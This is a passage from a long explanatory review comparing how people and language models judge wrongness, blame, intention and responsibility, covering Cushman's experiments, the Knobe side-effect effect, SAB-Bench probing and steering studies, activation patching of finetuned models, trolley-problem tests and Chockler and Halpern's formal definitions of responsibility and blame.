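| Yes | No | No | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The model gives the same answer to both questions every time, yet its ratings correlate at 0.98 with both people's wrongness ratings and their blame ratings. All three columns average 4.0. $D$ is one point and the gap for consequence is 21.5 points for the people in the table, while both are zero for the model.

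The correlations are high because the agent's belief has the largest effect in every column. Even the two human columns correlate at 0.93 with each other. People separate wrongness from blame mainly in cases like the failed attempt, which they rate 6 for wrongness and 5 for blame, and the accident, which they rate 2 and 3. The model's ratings fall midway between the two human ratings each time, and half-point differences in a few stories barely change a correlation across eight.

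*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) confirmed an earlier finding that models' ratings of 30 moral scenarios closely match people's, then changed a few words in the scenarios to change their meaning. People rated campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning for wrongfully convicted ones. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, rated the two campaigns about equally. Newer models may well rate them differently, but a good match on a fixed set of stories still doesn't show which details the answers depend on.

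### The nearest studies

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of Cushman's full design on current language models. This is a little surprising, since the experiment is inexpensive to run and Kupfer and colleagues still cited it in 2026 as evidence of how people judge wrongness. It is therefore still an open question whether current models separate wrongness from blame as people do, and existing studies provide only indirect evidence.

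*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) comes close to measuring $D$. It asks models about blame and punishment in separate prompts, using stories about negligence such as traffic accidents. But it asks about wrongness with a different set of stories, so nobody can calculate $D$ from its results. It tested whether inducing anger in a model makes its judgments harsher, as it does in people. Anger tended to raise blame and recommended punishment when the models reasoned before answering. When they answered without reasoning, the effect shrank, vanished or reversed in some of them.

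*Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both judgments, also on different stories. It tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge driverless cars more harshly than human drivers, as people do. The researchers collected the answers in 2023, so the results describe models that are now outdated.

In the first study, a semi-automated car kills a pedestrian, and either the human driver or the automated system is at fault. On a blame scale from 1 to 10, GPT-4 gave the human driver 8.30 and the system and its manufacturer 9.01. Chinese participants in an earlier experiment had given 7.42 and 7.92. GPT-3.5 did not reliably blame one more than the other. In the second study, GPT-4 rated the driver's action in four accidents caused by bad luck, such as a falling tree, from 0 (extremely wrong) to 1 (extremely right). It rated the driverless car's action 0.08 lower than the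 human driver's. The third study returned to blame, using a newly written crash in which a vehicle swerves to avoid another and kills someone on the pavement. GPT-4 gave the human driver 3.80 and the machine 6.72, while people gave 5.24 and 6.73, a much smaller difference.

Replacing the human driver with a machine raised GPT-4's wrongness ratings by 8% of the scale. It raised blame ratings by 8% of their scale in the first study and by 32% in the third. The effect on blame therefore either matches the effect on wrongness or exceeds it by 24 percentage points, depending on which crash we choose, so a direct test has to use the same stories for both questions. The targets also differed, since the blame question covered the manufacturer as well as the machine, while the wrongness question covered only the car.

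The second study does contain one comparison on the same stories. In the two accidents with a falling tree, GPT-4 rated the driverless car as less responsible than the human driver, although across all four accidents it rated the car's action as less right than the driver's. American participants in the original experiment had judged the car more responsible. GPT-4's explanations mentioned that a car has no intentions and that its developers share the responsibility. These ratings suggest that GPT-4 judged the act separately from the agent, but Chu and colleagues asked all the questions about an accident in a single conversation, so earlier answers could have influenced later ones.

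### Responsibility and blame in 32 models

The largest study to ask models for two judgments separately concerns responsibility and blame rather than wrongness. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) present SAB-Bench, a benchmark of 7,639 questions in English and Chinese. Each prompt contains one story and one question about one person in it, and the model answers "high", "medium", "low" or "no".

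In one story, a general orders an artillery strike during an exercise and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. Workers are cleaning one of them. The general doesn't know this, but the platoon leader does and chooses that building anyway. The soldier who carries out the order knows too, and the strike injures the workers. The benchmark has separate questions about how responsible each of the three is and how much each is to blame.

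About five eighths of the questions come from constructed stories like this one, whose details the researchers varied systematically. Some of these stories have a chain of command, some have a supervisor or parent who may have to answer for someone else, and most have neither. The rest of the questions come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. One language model rewrote the posts as short neutral stories, and another checked them.

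Yu and colleagues also recorded whether five features, which they call attribution dimensions, apply to each person:

| Dimension | The person... |
|---|---|
| Intention | performed the action deliberately |
| Voluntariness | acted freely, without orders, threats or strong pressure |
| Foreknowledge | knew that the harm could follow, or should have foreseen it |
| Controllability | had the practical means to prevent the harm |
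| Obligation | had a duty to prevent the harm |

The correct answers came from two social psychologists who worked independently. They chose the same level for 86.8% of the original 8,800 questions, and Yu and colleagues dropped the rest. The psychologists gave the following answers for the constructed stories.

| Question | High | Medium | Low | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 37.8% | 32.4% | 22.1% | 7.7% |
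| Blame | 23.8% | 23.5% | 27.3% | 25.3% |

The experts cleared people of blame about three times as often as they cleared them of responsibility. Their written guidelines helped them distinguish the two by explaining that a responsible person may deserve less blame if, for instance, they could not have foreseen the harm. The guidelines also defined each of the four levels. The models received neither the explanation nor the definitions, so they had no stated boundary between, for example, "medium" and "high".

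This handicap may be one reason for the modest scores. Grok-4.3 did best overall. It chose the same level as the experts 58.00% of the time, averaged over responsibility and blame. For each constructed story, Yu and colleagues also calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the people in the same order as the experts and −1 if it reverses the order. Grok-4.3 averaged 0.627. The table gives some results for responsibility and blame separately.

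| Model | Exact level, responsibility | Exact level, blame | Ranking, responsibility | Ranking, blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 55.97% | 60.03% | 0.552 | 0.702 |
| Step-3.7-flash | 55.15% | 57.72% | 0.588 | 0.650 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 55.21% | 53.77% | 0.515 | 0.657 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 56.49% | 49.51% | 0.542 | 0.604 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 54.08% | 48.52% | 0.501 | 0.624 |
| Average of all 32 | 43.10% | 39.82% | 0.348 | 0.400 |

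Most models matched the exact level more often for responsibility than for blame, but ranked people more accurately for blame. Yu and colleagues suggest that an exact level of blame requires a finer judgment of severity and mitigating circumstances, so a model can rank people correctly by blame without matching the exact levels.

The first half of this pattern may simply reflect that the experts' responsibility answers cluster more than their blame answers, which makes them easier to guess. On the benchmark's own counts, always picking the most common level for the type of story would get about 43% of the responsibility questions right, but only about 34% of the blame questions. This guessing strategy does nine points better on responsibility, while the models do just over three points better on average. Relative to that baseline, the models did better on blame by both measures.

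The models also differed widely. The nine that the researchers reached through companies' own services averaged 54.50% on responsibility and 52.59% on blame, while the 23 they ran themselves, some of which are tiny, averaged 38.64% and 34.82%. Among those 23, bigger models agreed more with the experts. The models from Anthropic and Google, and the two that OpenAI offers only through its own service, were small, fast versions, so the results probably understate what the best models can do.

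Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised average accuracy from 40.45% to 43.13%. Telling the models to consider the five dimensions helped less (41.93%), and asking them to review their first answer did not help.

Models had the most trouble ranking people's responsibility when one person supervised or commanded another. Grok-4.3's rank correlation for responsibility was 0.665 in ordinary stories, 0.320 in chains of command and 0.231 in stories with a supervisor or parent. The experts also disagreed more often about responsibility in the latter two kinds of story, which suggests that these cases are harder.

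### Whether the two answers differ

Yu and colleagues do not report, in the main results or the appendices, how often a model gives the same person different levels of responsibility and blame. That figure would be the most relevant to whether models separate the two judgments. The study scores each answer against the experts' answers and never compares a model's two answers with each other.

The scores don't show whether a model separates responsibility from blame. The experts' answers to the constructed stories imply that they assigned different levels of responsibility and blame to roughly 23% of people or more. A model that always repeated its responsibility answer when asked about blame would get at least one of the two wrong in each of those cases. But if the true figure is 23%, such a model could still average 88%, far above what any model achieved, so a model could score 58% with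 or without making the distinction. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of kidney allocation, models agreed with people about patients' responsibility for harmful behaviour but assigned less fault, which is some evidence that they separate the two. The raw answers to SAB-Bench could settle the question for 32 models.

Even then, we would learn nothing about judgments of wrongness, because the benchmark has no question about how wrong the act was. Every story also ends badly, so we can't measure the effect of the outcome.

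The benchmark's "intention" also differs from the everyday idea of meaning harm. In Cushman's sculpture class, Jenny welds the metal deliberately in all eight versions, so Yu and colleagues would mark intention as present in every one, including the pure accident. Cushman's "belief" falls partly under the benchmark's "foreknowledge", which also covers harm that a person should have foreseen and so mixes knowledge with negligence. The benchmark has no counterpart to Cushman's "desire".

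The reference answers are also limited because they came from only two psychologists, who may not represent the public. Dropping the questions they disagreed on removed 1,161 that were probably among the less clear-cut, where it would be most useful to know whether a model distinguishes a bad act from a blameworthy person.

### Intention and obligation inside five small models

Yu and colleagues also looked for the five dimensions inside five open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which the next layer uses. The researchers recorded the hidden state $z$ at the moment when the model was about to write its answer. For each dimension, they then trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates the probability that the dimension is present:

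$$p = \sigma(w \cdot z + b)$$

The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight from the list $w$, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and converts the total into a probability with the function $\sigma$. If a probe works on stories it was not trained on, the hidden state contains information about that dimension. For the constructed stories, the researchers trained probes on seven types of event and tested them on the eighth, so a probe for obligation might be tested on a drowning after training only on other types of event, such as traffic accidents and food allergies.

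Intention and obligation were the easiest to detect. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the two Qwen models, the probes approached 90% accuracy (chance is 50%). Foreknowledge was harder to detect, especially in the two smallest models. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance. In the three larger models, the real probes also beat a classifier given only fragments of the story's wording, so they were detecting more than characteristic words.

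A working probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test that, the researchers changed the hidden state and watched the answer. The weights $w$ define a direction, the one in which the probe's evidence for a dimension grows fastest. The researchers removed the part of $w$ that overlapped with the other dimensions' probes, scaled what was left to length 1, and called the result $v$. Then they added a multiple of it to the hidden state:

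$$\tilde{z} = z + \eta\alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and $\eta$ is +1 to strengthen the dimension or −1 to weaken it. If the model's original answer was that the platoon leader bears medium responsibility, strengthening intention should move the answer towards "high" and weakening it towards "low". If the original answer was "high" or "no", it could move in only one direction.

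The researchers counted a question as a success only if every possible change moved the answer the right way. A dimension passed at a given layer if significantly more than half the questions succeeded in comparisons with the original answer, with a random change of the same size, and with a change derived from shuffled labels. This standard is demanding, so a failure does not show that the model ignores the dimension.

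Edits worked best 60% of the way through the layers, where 33 of the 50 combinations of model, question and dimension passed, compared with six at 20% and nine at the last layer. Intention and obligation passed in all five models, for both responsibility and blame, at 60% and 80%. Controllability rarely passed anywhere.

Intention and obligation probably gave the clearest effects partly because the probes detected them best, and a more accurate probe yields a better direction. They may also be easier to find in the text. A story usually makes clear that someone acted on purpose, and words like "supervisor" or "parent" signal a duty, but recognizing foreknowledge requires keeping track of who knew what. This can't be the whole explanation, because roles in the constructed stories largely determine voluntariness as well as obligation, and the probes detected voluntariness less reliably.

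A more serious doubt about the edits is that a probe trained to detect intention might partly detect that the model is about to give a high rating. People who act deliberately or have a duty tend to get higher responsibility and blame ratings, and the researchers read the hidden state just before the model answered, when it presumably also contained the coming answer. Adding the probe's direction would then raise the rating without involving intention at all. Neither the random changes nor the shuffled labels would reveal this.

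Yu and colleagues also repeated the analysis at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes worked slightly better there on average (73.8% against 71.1%), so information about the dimensions is already present by then. Editing the hidden state there also shifted the final answers in several models, particularly the Llama ones, but much less consistently.

Two of the five models are also poor at moral judgment. The smallest Llama model matched the experts on about 14% of responsibility questions and 16% of blame questions, worse than picking one of the four levels at random. The smallest DeepSeek model did about as well as random picking. If intention changes the answers of such models, that is weak evidence about models that can do the task.

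In the Qwen models, changing foreknowledge passed the tests for responsibility but not for blame. This doesn't show that the models separate the two judgments internally, because one test can pass and another narrowly fail when the underlying effects are nearly the same. To test for a separation, the researchers would have to apply the same edit to both questions and compare how far each answer moves. This comparison is $D$ again, with a change inside the model instead of a change in the story.

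## Intention and side effects

If Jenny welds the metal because she wants to burn her partner, the burn is her goal. If she burns her partner to make them drop the metal and lose a class competition, the burn is a means. If she only wants to join the metal but knows that the heat will reach her partner's hand, the burn is a foreseen side effect.

Some of Cushman's stories involve side effects, where an agent expects a harm without wanting it. Based on his figures, expecting the burn affected wrongness ratings about 1.7 times as much as wanting it did ($\sqrt{62/21}$), and blame ratings about twice as much ($\sqrt{50/13}$). His design does not separate wanting a harm for its own sake from wanting it as a means.

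Many philosophers also think this difference matters. The doctrine of double effect holds, roughly, that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good purpose, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that purpose. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark of moral decision-making, traces the trolley problem to Philippa Foot's analysis of this doctrine. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one kills that person as a side effect. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's footbridge version, someone stops the trolley by pushing a man in front of it, so the trolley hitting him is the means of saving the five.

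Foreseen side effects are also hard to classify in the Path Model, which has one set of questions for intentional harms and another for unintentional ones. The agent was neither trying to cause these effects nor surprised by them.

### The chairman and the environment

Malle and Knobe reported in 1997 that people call an effect intentional only if the agent was trying to bring it about. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), Knobe judged this conclusion too hasty. He gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman. The vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Other participants read the same story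 with "help" in place of "harm".

Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he helped it intentionally, although he cared just as little about the environment in both stories. This is called the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect. It appeared again when 42 people read about a lieutenant who sends a squad up a hill without caring what happens to the soldiers. When the order put the soldiers in the line of fire, 77% said he put them there intentionally, compared with 30% who said he intentionally took them out of the line of fire when the order had that effect.

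Across both experiments, participants gave the agent an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame but 1.4 for praise. These ratings correlated with judgments of intentionality at 0.53. Knobe suggested that the difference between blame and praise might explain the difference in judgments of intentionality. The correlation is weak evidence for this because it combines the harm and help stories. The harm stories produced both higher ratings and more answers of "intentional", so the two would correlate even if they were unrelated among people who read the same story.

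A much larger replication avoids this problem. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, put the chairman story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. They found a bigger difference than Knobe had: 90.5% called the harm intentional, while 7.5% called the help intentional. Among people who read about the harm, those who called it intentional rated the chairman's blame at 5.3 out of 6, and those who didn't rated it at 3.7. Judgments of intention and blame are therefore correlated within a single story. But participants answered the blame question first, so some may have chosen their answer about intention to fit the blame they had already assigned.

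The gap between the two stories also varied between groups. It was about 20 percentage points smaller among first-generation immigrants than among people without a migration background, and about 11 points larger among managers than among non-managers. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues conclude that no single explanation is likely to cover everyone.

### Why intent may not be an independent input

Most accounts of blame treat intention as something people work out before they decide how much blame to assign. The side-effect effect suggests that a moral judgment may already have influenced what they take the intention to be. Let $M$ stand for the agent's state of mind as the story describes it, $H$ for how bad the effect is, $I$ for how intentional the effect seems and $B$ for blame. In the simplest version,

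$$I = mM + kH, \qquad B = aI + cH.$$

The other letters are weights. If we put the first equation into the second, we get

$$B = amM + (ak + c)H.$$

When a researcher makes a side effect worse and blame rises, the increase is $ak + c$. The harm raises blame directly ($c$) and also indirectly, because people see more intention in the same state of mind ($ak$). Blame ratings alone can't separate the two. If $k$ is large, a judge who says "I blame him more because he meant it" may be counting the harm twice.

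In Cushman's stories, $k$ is probably small, since harm hardly raised wrongness ratings. But Cushman states plainly what the agent wanted and expected. In the chairman's story, readers learn only that he doesn't care, so they have to decide whether knowingly causing harm out of indifference counts as causing it intentionally.

### Bias or competent use of the word

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether people who show the side-effect effect are making a mistake. On one view, "intentionally" describes only the agent's state of mind. The chairman's state of mind is the same in both stories, so by this account people who give different answers have let their disapproval distort a factual judgment, much as Alicke's theory of blame validation predicts.

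In *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist*, Knobe argues instead that moral considerations are part of the basic abilities people use to understand one another. If so, people who call the harm intentional and the help unintentional are using the concept of intentional action correctly, and it is a mistake to assume the concept is purely psychological.

Another possible explanation is that the chairman's state of mind differs between the two stories. There is a good reason not to harm the environment, and he knowingly sets it aside when he says he doesn't care. In the other story he has nothing to set aside, because there is no comparable reason not to help the environment. The same words may therefore show a willingness to do damage in one story and only a lack of interest in the other. On this explanation, people are responding to a real difference between the two chairmen, and $k$ could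 be zero.

If the effect were a simple error, people should show less of it when they think harder or can see the inconsistency. *Does reflection reduce the epistemic side‐effect effect?* (2026) describes three experiments designed to reduce errors, using methods such as showing people the harm and help stories together and explaining the effect to them. The paper presents the results as a challenge to the error view. The experiments tested a parallel effect, in which people attribute knowledge differently in harm and help stories, so the results are only indirect evidence about intentionality.

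Researchers can partly avoid the dispute by asking about an agent's "intention" instead of whether the agent acted "intentionally". In *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*, Knobe and Burra report that people's use of "intention" depends on what they believe about the agent's mind, whereas their use of "intentionally" also depends on whether the behaviour was good or bad. "Was it his intention to harm the environment?" should therefore be a better test of what people believe about the agent's mind than "Did he harm it intentionally?" A model may also answer the two questions differently, so results from one don't necessarily apply to the other.

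### Unanimous models

Almeida and colleagues repeated the chairman experiment, among others, on GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 Chat 70b, all released in 2023. They collected 100 responses from each model, divided between the harm and help stories, and set the temperature fairly high to encourage varied answers. Like the human participants, the models first rated blame or praise from 0 to 6 and then answered a yes-or-no question about intention, so the first answer may have influenced the second.

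GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 always labeled the harm intentional and never the help. Llama 2 showed the same effect, but more weakly. The models' blame ratings for the harm also varied little, with an average standard deviation of 0.30, compared with 1.32 for people. In the help story, Claude 2.1 gave the chairman 3 out of 6 for praise every time.

The gap between these models' answers to the two stories was 100 percentage points, compared with 59 in Knobe's park and 83 in the German sample. So how much the models exaggerated the human effect depends a good deal on which people we compare them with. We also can't tell from a yes/no question how far a model is from changing its answer.

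Unanimity also rules out the most useful comparison for studying blame. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues could compare the blame ratings of the 1,042 people who called the harm intentional with those of the 110 who didn't. GPT-4 always called the harm intentional, so there is no second group to compare. Its blame could depend heavily on intention, or it could ignore intention and follow the harm, and its answers would fit either equally well. Even thousands more answers to the same story wouldn't help if they were all the same.

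An earlier test on GPT-3.5 had the same problem. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) reports that the model gave the chairman the highest level of blame for the harm in every run, which made the planned statistical analysis unusable. In the help story, the model gave him the highest level of praise in 99.2% of runs, whereas people gave him hardly any.

### Patching the effect out of a model

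Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, used 80 stories and did not ask about blame. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates how intentionally he caused their deaths on a scale from 0 to 10. Half the stories have a harmful side effect and half a helpful one. The size of the effect on ratings is the average for the harmful stories minus the average for the helpful ones.

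The researchers tested two versions of each model. The pretrained version has only learned to predict text, while the finetuned version was also trained to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Each version rated every story 283 times.

| Model | Gap, pretrained | Gap, finetuned | Smallest gap after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
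| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

In an earlier study, 22 people who rated 20 of the same stories had a gap of 3.15. The finetuned Gemma model had a larger gap than this, and the other two models had much smaller ones. Within the Gemma family, the gap seems to grow with model size. It was 3.08 for the finetuned model with 2 billion parameters and 6.07 for the one with 27 billion. But the finetuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters had a gap of 1.70, about the same as the one with 8 billion.

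Finetuning made harm look more intentional, but it also raised the average intentionality rating for helpful side effects in all three main models, for instance from 3.55 to 6.39 in Mistral. People rated helpful side effects 4.47. Unlike most people, the three finetuned models therefore leaned towards calling even helpful side effects intentional.

To find where the effect arises, Raimondi and colleagues used patching, which replaces part of one model's internal processing with another's:

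1. Give a story to the pretrained model and save the hidden state that it produces at a chosen layer.
2. Give the same story to the finetuned model, but replace its hidden state at that layer with the saved one.
3. Let the finetuned model's remaining layers process the replacement and produce a rating.
4. Do this for all 80 stories and calculate the gap between harmful and helpful side effects.
5. Start again with the next layer, until every layer has had a turn.

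In symbols, the patched rating of story $x$ at layer $l$ is

$$r_l(x) = F_{l+1 \to L}\big(h_l^{\text{pre}}(x)\big),$$

where $h_l^{\text{pre}}(x)$ is the pretrained model's hidden state and $F_{l+1 \to L}$ stands for the finetuned model's layers from $l+1$ to the last. No parameters change, so the finetuned model goes back to normal as soon as the patching stops. At the best layer, the gap vanished in Llama and Mistral and almost vanished in Gemma. The researchers conclude that finetuning introduces the effect and that a small set of middle-to-late layers encodes it.

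The evidence for the first conclusion is fairly good, since the gap was much larger in the finetuned version of every model tested. But a pretrained model may not be rating the story at all. Numbers chosen almost at random would also average near the middle of the scale for both kinds of story, as the pretrained Llama's did (5.59 and 5.35). The absence of a gap might then mean that the model made no judgment, rather than an unbiased one.

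The second conclusion is more doubtful. In the formula, inserting the pretrained hidden state at layer $l$ amounts to using the pretrained model up to layer $l$ and the finetuned model above it. If the gap then vanishes, the effect required finetuning somewhere in layers 1 to $l$, but not necessarily at layer $l$ itself.

The hybrids also lost other effects of finetuning. Raimondi and colleagues describe the decline on four general benchmarks as around 1%, which is the correct average, but some scores changed more, in both directions. Patching reduced Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, from 55.9% to 46.1%, compared with 42.6% for the pretrained version. It raised Mistral's score on MMLU, a broad exam, from 53.3% to 59.3%, compared with 59.5% for the pretrained version. On both tests, the patched Mistral scored closer to the pretrained model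 than to the finetuned one, so the patch may be removing much of the finetuning, and the side-effect effect along with it.

It is also unclear what the replaced hidden states contained. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) notes that a component which changes a model's moral answer might respond to moral content, to any judgment about how people should behave (including etiquette), or just to a particular word. Stories about killing babies differ from stories about helping people in all these ways. A useful control would be a story whose side effect is bad but not immoral, such as one in which a chairman knowingly makes his own office uglier.

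Even a perfectly targeted patch would improve the model only if the side-effect effect is a bias. If Knobe is right that moral considerations are part of the concept of intentional action, the patched model would use the word "intentionally" less accurately.

### Means, side effects and omissions

In both versions of the chairman story, the effect on the environment is a side effect. To compare side effects with means, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, created a benchmark called OffTheRails. They began with a causal diagram that links an action, a harm and a good result, and varied three features:

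- In the means version, the action causes the harm and the harm leads to the good result. In the side-effect version, the action causes the harm and the good result separately.
- An avoidable harm depends on what the agent does, while an unavoidable one would happen anyway through some other cause.
- The agent either causes the harm by acting or fails to stop someone else from causing it.

GPT-4 then filled in a template with details such as a character, an action and a harm, and the researchers joined these into stories. Each of the 50 scenarios had eight versions, one for each combination of the three features, which gave 400 stories. GPT-4 did not reliably distinguish means from side effects when it wrote both versions together, so the researchers generated them separately and checked them before adding the other features.

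One hundred people rated 80 of the stories, from ten scenarios with mild harms. They judged whether the act was permissible and whether the agent intended the harm. They rated the act 0.09 less permissible and the harm 0.19 more intended when the harm was a means than when it was a side effect. Whether the agent could have avoided the harm made a larger difference, 0.24 for permissibility and 0.33 for intention.

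Fränken and colleagues also predicted that people would judge harmful actions as less permissible than harmful omissions. They report no credible effect, but by their estimate people rated actions 0.08 more permissible, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.15. This may be because the omissions in these stories involve letting a colleague act rather than letting a natural process continue.

GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 followed the human pattern for means and avoidable harms when judging both permissibility and intention, and neither clearly distinguished actions from omissions. The two models' answers correlated more strongly on permissibility (0.63) than on intention (0.30). On intention, they often gave a neutral answer or the lowest rating, which left little variation to compare with people's answers.

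A bigger weakness is that the harms described as means in these stories may actually be side effects. In one story, an architect called Noor renovates a park, and the work deprives residents of a place they love "as a means to" improving its facilities. The residents' disappointment is a side effect of closing the park, because it does nothing to improve the facilities. In the footbridge case, by contrast, the trolley stops only because it hits the man. If other stories have the same flaw, people and models may have been responding to the phrase "as a means to", which could also explain why the effect was so small.

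### Newer models

The footbridge case is a better example of harm as a means. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) compared it with the original trolley problem in two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and two reasoning models from 2025, o3 and o3-mini. When he asked whether it was morally permissible to pull the lever, all four answered yes at least 97% of the time. GPT-4o never answered yes to pushing the man, however the question was worded. When Himmelreich described the footbridge scene in full and asked whether to push, o3-mini answered yes 71% of the time and o3 43%.

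Most of these models therefore treated the two cases differently, as the doctrine of double effect recommends. The reasoning models were often more willing to push. But pushing a man also involves physical force, which itself affects people's judgments, so the difference may not come from using him as a means. Answers also depended on the question's wording, with GPT-4o-mini agreeing to pushing in 92% of answers when Himmelreich asked whether pushing was permissible and in at most 7% when he asked "Should I?"

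In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 100 moral scenarios with reasoning switched off and then on. The scenarios included the footbridge case and a variant with a looped track, in which the trolley would come back and hit the five if the one person's body didn't stop it. Nobody is pushed in the looped-track variant, so it separates using someone as a means from using physical force. Switching on reasoning changed the yes/no verdict in 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5.

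These were light reasoning settings, and Claude averaged only 33 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning per case, so longer reasoning might change more verdicts. Madur did not ask the models whether the agent intended the harm, but released the models' raw answers, so anyone could check whether they treat the looped track differently from the ordinary one.

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) reports that models can match people's verdicts while inferring less malice than people do. The pattern appeared in four frontier models and five earlier ones, although the researchers examined the internal mechanism in only one open model with 12 billion parameters. This finding is compatible with the unanimous answers about the chairman, because someone can cause harm intentionally out of indifference, without malice. But it makes predicting whether a current model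 will infer too much or too little bad intent from a harmful act difficult.

Cases in which intention and outcome don't match, such as accidents and failed attempts, would test this best. *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents* used a well-established set of stories that includes both, along with intentional harms and harmless acts. Adolescents living in institutions judged accidental harm as less permissible than a comparison group did. A model that inferred intention from results would judge accidents too harshly and failed attempts too leniently. Nobody appears to have published a test of current models with this design either.

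## Causation, outcomes and luck

When Jenny's weld burns her partner's hand, she is clearly the cause. But many harms have several causes, and people then have to judge how much each person contributed. Computer scientists have proposed exact definitions of this contribution. These are useful here because they separate what an agent caused from what the agent could have expected, two things that everyday blame tends to mix.

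### Responsibility as a count of changes

On the simplest test of causation, you caused an outcome if it would not have happened without you. Suppose Mr. B beats Mr. G by six votes to five. Each of Mr. B's six voters counts as a cause, because he would not have won without that person's vote. But if he wins 11–0, no single vote makes a difference, so the test implies that nobody caused his victory.

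Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this by asking how far each voter was from making a difference. They define a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

$$r = \frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person. Someone who is not a cause at all has a responsibility of 0.

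In the 6–5 vote, each vote for Mr. B is already decisive, so $k$ is 0 and each of his voters has a responsibility of 1. In the 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch to Mr. G before any remaining vote became decisive, so $k$ is 5 and each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the vote were 1001–0, each voter's responsibility would be 1/501.

These numbers don't add up to a fixed total. The responsibilities of the six voters in the close election add up to 6, and those of the eleven in the landslide add up to 11/6. A responsibility of 1 means that the outcome depended on that person, and an outcome can depend on several people at once.

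The result also depends on the description of the case. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. If the description includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, nothing distinguishes the two children, so both count as causes. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, only Suzy is a cause. Her responsibility is 1/2, because one thing (Billy's throw) would have to change before the outcome depended on her. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers this dependence on the description an advantage, because it turns a vague dispute about causation into one about which description fits the facts better. That seems fair, but the formula doesn't help with choosing the description, which is often the hard part of assessing someone's conduct.

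There is some evidence that people judge responsibility in roughly this way. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Gerstenberg and Lagnado had groups play a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's definition predicted how much responsibility people assigned to each player better than either the simple test of causation or a rule based on how far each player's count was from the right answer.

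### Blame as expected responsibility

Responsibility in this sense takes no account of what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern bring that in through their definition of blame, which is the responsibility the agent could have expected to have before acting:

$$\text{blame} = \sum_s P(s)\, r(s)$$

Here $s$ ranges over the situations the agent might have been in, $P(s)$ is how likely the agent thought $s$ was, and $r(s)$ is the agent's responsibility for the outcome in $s$.

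Their example is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One has live bullets, the others have blanks, and none of them knows who has the live ones. They all fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But each thought there was a one in ten chance that his bullets were live, so each man's degree of blame is $\tfrac{1}{10} \times 1 + \tfrac{9}{10} \times 0 = \tfrac{1}{10}$.

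In another of their cases, a doctor prescribes a drug that kills a patient with high blood pressure. The doctor's responsibility may well be 1. If he had no idea that the drug was dangerous for such patients, his blame is 0. But Chockler and Halpern point out that what he should have known may matter more in law. Suppose a competent doctor would have known that the drug kills one such patient in five. If we put that belief into the formula instead of the doctor's own, his blame rises to 0.2. The formula can therefore account for negligence if someone can specify what a competent doctor would have believed.

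The theory does not allow for moral luck. Its probabilities describe the situation before the agent acts, so nothing that happens afterwards can change how much blame the agent deserves. The marksman who killed the prisoner deserves no more blame than any of the nine who fired blanks. If Hal and Peter were equally drunk on equally busy roads, they are equally to blame for endangering a child, although only Peter is responsible for a death. Outcomes therefore affect responsibility but not blame in the theory, whereas they affected how much blame Cushman's participants assigned. Either people include something in blame that the formula leaves out, or a bad outcome changes their view of what the agent should have expected.

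### What else the agent could have done

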